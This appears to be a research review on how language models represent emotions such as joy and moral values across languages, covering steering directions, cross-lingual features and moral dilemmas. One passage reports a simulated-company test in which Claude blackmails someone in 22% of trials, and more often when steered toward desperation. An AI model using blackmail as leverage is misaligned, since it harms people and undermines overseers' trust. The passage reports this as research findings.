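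Part of the valence axis comes from vocabulary. Hollowell's first study averaged the fixed embeddings of the words in each story, before any layer of the model had processed them. This average reflects which words a story contains but not how they fit together, yet it still gave a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence. Stories about joy and grief evidently use different words even when they don't name the emotion. For arousal, the correlation was 0.18.

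These directions barely separate joy from similar emotions. In Gemma 2 27B, the similarity between the directions for "joyful" and "happy" was 0.98, where 1 means identical. Hollowell also searched 47,274 documents for the place where each direction was most active. Eight of the ten directions for joyful emotions peaked at the same place, a number that replaced a person's name in an anonymised chat. The passages around such peaks usually suited the emotion, but the peaks often fell on numbers or punctuation.

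The model may distinguish joy from happiness in ways that averaging over many stories hides. The researchers have so far found something closer to a broad concept of cheerful good feeling than to the specific meaning Wierzbicka gives *joy*.

### Acting joyful and valuing joy

The directions also affect what Claude chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction to the description of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. The "hostile" direction lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce that chance from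 50% to about 15%.

Steering can also make the model behave badly. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, recount a test in which Claude could blackmail someone at a simulated company. Without steering, it did so in 22% of trials. Steering it toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions, meaning that these internal representations lead it to behave in ways that resemble a person with an emotion. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in the activations, because each direction tracks the emotion relevant to the current passage.

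The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no such reorganisation in Claude. They add that brain studies have not found one consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. To them, a consistent direction for fear in Claude looks more like a learned meaning than an emotion.

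The argument about consistency is weaker than it seems, since averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the stories differ. The claim that steering never changes what the model attends to is also uncertain, because attention in these models depends on the activations. But Goldenberg and Gross's conclusion would be encouraging for someone teaching value concepts, because they accept that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, which is all that grasping joy requires.

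Whether Claude values joy is a separate question, because valuing joy would require trying to bring it about. The choices between activities are the closest evidence of this, but Claude was only stating preferences, and the bliss wasn't anyone's in particular. The blackmail result shows that a model can represent an emotion well enough to act on it while harming the people around it.

### One model, several languages

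If joy has a core that all languages share, a model that reads several languages might represent it the same way in each. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, tested this for English and Chinese in a Gemma model and a Llama model. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one kind of thing. For each of 26 emotions, they recorded which features responded to a small set of related words in each language.

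They then used the features to predict how pleasant and arousing people find 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese ones. Features that the two languages shared predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together. Features that responded to neither language's emotion words did worse. Predictions were less accurate when the researchers trained the predictor on one language and tested it on the other. Pleasantness was again easier to predict than arousal.

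The shared features may have little to do with emotion. In one version of the analysis, the English emotion words activated 8,249 of about 16,000 features and the Chinese ones 7,947, about half each. Two random sets of that size would share about 4,000 features by chance. The features that neither set activated may also be ones that few ordinary words activate, and if so, they would predict almost anything badly. A fairer comparison would use the features shared by English and Chinese words for tools or animals.

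Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, claim to have found a "universal emotional subspace". They took directions from machine-written sentences and compared them with human writing, including Hindi short stories, Italian comments on online videos and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In one Llama model, the average similarity was 0.84 for both English and non-English texts. But in every model, classifiers using these representations identified the labelled emotion less than half the time on average. The human-written texts make this a better test than translated stories would, although the comparison covers only emotions labelled in both sets.

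Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, looked only for valence. They wrote one short story for each of eight emotions and one neutral story, had a model paraphrase each story 50 times, and found the axis along which the nine averages differed most. They then compared the axes from three languages. A similarity of 1 means two axes point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

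| Languages | Similarity | Angle between the axes |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 0.47 | 62° |
| Spanish and French | 0.46 | 63° |
| English and French | 0.16 | 81° |

The axes match only partly. Culture may not be the cause, because there is no obvious reason why English speakers' idea of a pleasant feeling should be so much closer to the Spanish idea than to the French one. There are also only nine stories, and the only one for joy is about an unexpected letter of acceptance. It therefore includes surprise, which Wierzbicka treats as part of Russian *sčast'e* but not of English *happiness*.

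Another of their tests suggests that the model matters as much as the language. They used the axis to sort English film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. When the axis was derived from English stories in Qwen3-4B, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples. When it was derived from the same stories in Japanese, Arabic and Russian, it did no better than chance. An older model built for many languages, mT0, succeeded in all three. If the concept of pleasantness alone were enough to make the axis the same in every language, Qwen should have succeeded too.

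Radwan and colleagues also compared the axis with the brain activity of 123 people watching 28 emotional videos. Predictions from the brain recordings correlated at 0.80 with the videos' positions on the axis and at 0.86 with people's own ratings of how pleasant the videos were. The text-based axis and the brain recordings therefore both separate pleasant videos from unpleasant ones, though brains and language models may still represent pleasantness differently.

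None of these comparisons tests an emotion that belongs to one culture. Wu and colleagues mention German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, but they used the same 26 categories for English and Chinese. A direct test would be to extract a direction for *saudade* from stories by Portuguese writers and check whether it activates on English stories about the same kind of longing.

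### Moral judgments in six languages

Some of the broadest evidence on moral values comes from models' answers rather than their activations. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set came with judgments collected separately from speakers of each language, so the researchers could compare the models' answers in a language with its speakers' judgments. The scores below combine two kinds of error, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

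| Language | Agreement with its speakers' judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The low score for Hindi could mean that the models understand Hindi poorly, or that they understand it well and apply values learned mainly from English text. Another set of dilemmas came from China, with judgments by Chinese people. The models did slightly better on these in Russian and English than in Chinese, although they should have done best in Chinese if writing in Chinese led them to adopt Chinese values.

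Farid and colleagues also examined whether care, meaning protecting people from harm, explained the models' decisions. In translated dilemmas, wording associated with care made the models more likely to permit an action in four of the six languages. In the dilemmas with native judgments, care didn't significantly predict decisions in any language.

The two analyses measured care differently, which limits what this contrast can show. The first counted words from a translated English dictionary of moral terms, while the second used questionnaire scores for the moral values of the people who had judged each dilemma. A model could consistently protect people from harm even if its decisions didn't follow those scores.

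The models' explanations differed less than their decisions did. The best-performing model reasoned most often about consequences in every language except Hindi, where it reasoned most often about duty. A second model classified the explanations, though its labels agreed fairly well with an expert's on a sample of 40.

Farid and colleagues then searched the training data of another model, OLMo 2, for phrases from its answers. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched the sources word for word, and the sources were mostly in the same language as the answer. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can develop from different texts. But a Chinese phrase can hardly match anything except Chinese text, so the search would miss a moral idea the model had learned from English and expressed in Chinese. That is a real possibility for a model trained mainly on English.

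### What a shared direction would show

Suppose researchers found a direction for joy that worked equally well in every language a model knows. At least three explanations would fit:

1. Any capable learner would form the concept of joy, so the model did too.
2. People everywhere have the concept because they have similar bodies and lives, and the model learned it from their writing.
3. The model learned the concept mainly from English and reuses it for other languages, perhaps because it has read many translations.

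Only the first explanation involves convergence. A language model's success is weak evidence for it, because the people who wrote the training text had already decided which cases count as joy and explained them to one another. The second explanation would support universality among humans, and the third would support neither convergence nor universality. The English advantage in moral judgments fits the third explanation. The failure of Qwen's axis with translated stories also fits it, if the model learned its concept of pleasantness mainly from English.

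Even a model trained on human text may not represent valence the way people do. Radwan and colleagues tested 14 models, and in three older ones, including Pythia-1.4B, the valence axis hardly matched people's ratings of the videos. Size can't fully explain this, because the much newer Qwen3-0.6B matched the ratings closely with fewer than half as many parameters as Pythia.

The models' success shows that language can convey much of the concept of joy to a learner with no body and no childhood. A model can tell a happy anniversary from a sad one even though nobody taught it what joy is by pointing to a party. This counts against the idea that only those who have felt joy can learn to recognise it, unless the models do feel something. It doesn't show how well a mind could learn the concept without human writing.

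### Experiments that would tell more

None of this evidence covers freedom. It isn't an emotion, and it isn't among the five moral values that Farid and colleagues measured (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). This kind of method should work for freedom, since Radwan and colleagues applied theirs to 20 other concepts, some of them abstract, and got very good results for 17.

Researchers could extract a direction in a model's activations from stories about captives, slaves and released prisoners that never use a word for freedom. They could then describe a worker who may not leave his employer until he has repaid a debt, and raise the debt from one day's wages to twenty years' wages, as Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose of painkiller. If cultures share the core of the concept but draw its boundaries differently, the direction should respond to captives in every language,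 but the size of debt at which its response changes should vary between languages.

A model that knows many languages may average out such differences, so training a separate model on each language would be better. Researchers have already done this with small models, as in the experiment with capital cities, but that experiment didn't test values. Love would be a suitable first case, since Austronesian languages group it with pity. A model trained only on Tagalog should place love closer to pity than a model trained only on English does. If it didn't, the shared words in the dictionaries would be weak evidence of how people use the concepts. The training data would have to exclude translations, which might leave too little text for smaller languages.

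In another experiment, researchers could remove every passage about joy from the training text and then teach the model the concept from examples. They could compare the number of examples it needed with the number needed for an artificial category, such as one that groups joy indoors with fear outdoors. If joy took far fewer, it would be a natural concept for a learner that already knows a lot about people, though the model would still have learned about people from human writing.

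Researchers could test convergence only with a learner trained without human text. Joy would be especially hard to test because they would have to decide what counts as a good feeling in such a learner. One candidate is reward, the signal a program receives when it has done well. Hollowell describes a 2026 study by Han and colleagues, who trained language models with reward and found an internal axis that reflected how well things were going for the model. This axis aligned closely with the valence axis from emotion stories. But the models had already been trained on human descriptions of good and bad feelings, so the match doesn't show that reward alone would produce a concept of joy.

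The equivalent test for freedom is easier to design. Programs could learn by trial and error in a simulated world where they can lock one another in, make threats or withhold food. Researchers would look for a single direction in a learner's internal state that becomes active whenever another program stops the learner from pursuing its goal, by any method. They could then test whether the same direction becomes active when the obstacle is accidental, such as a door blown shut by the wind.
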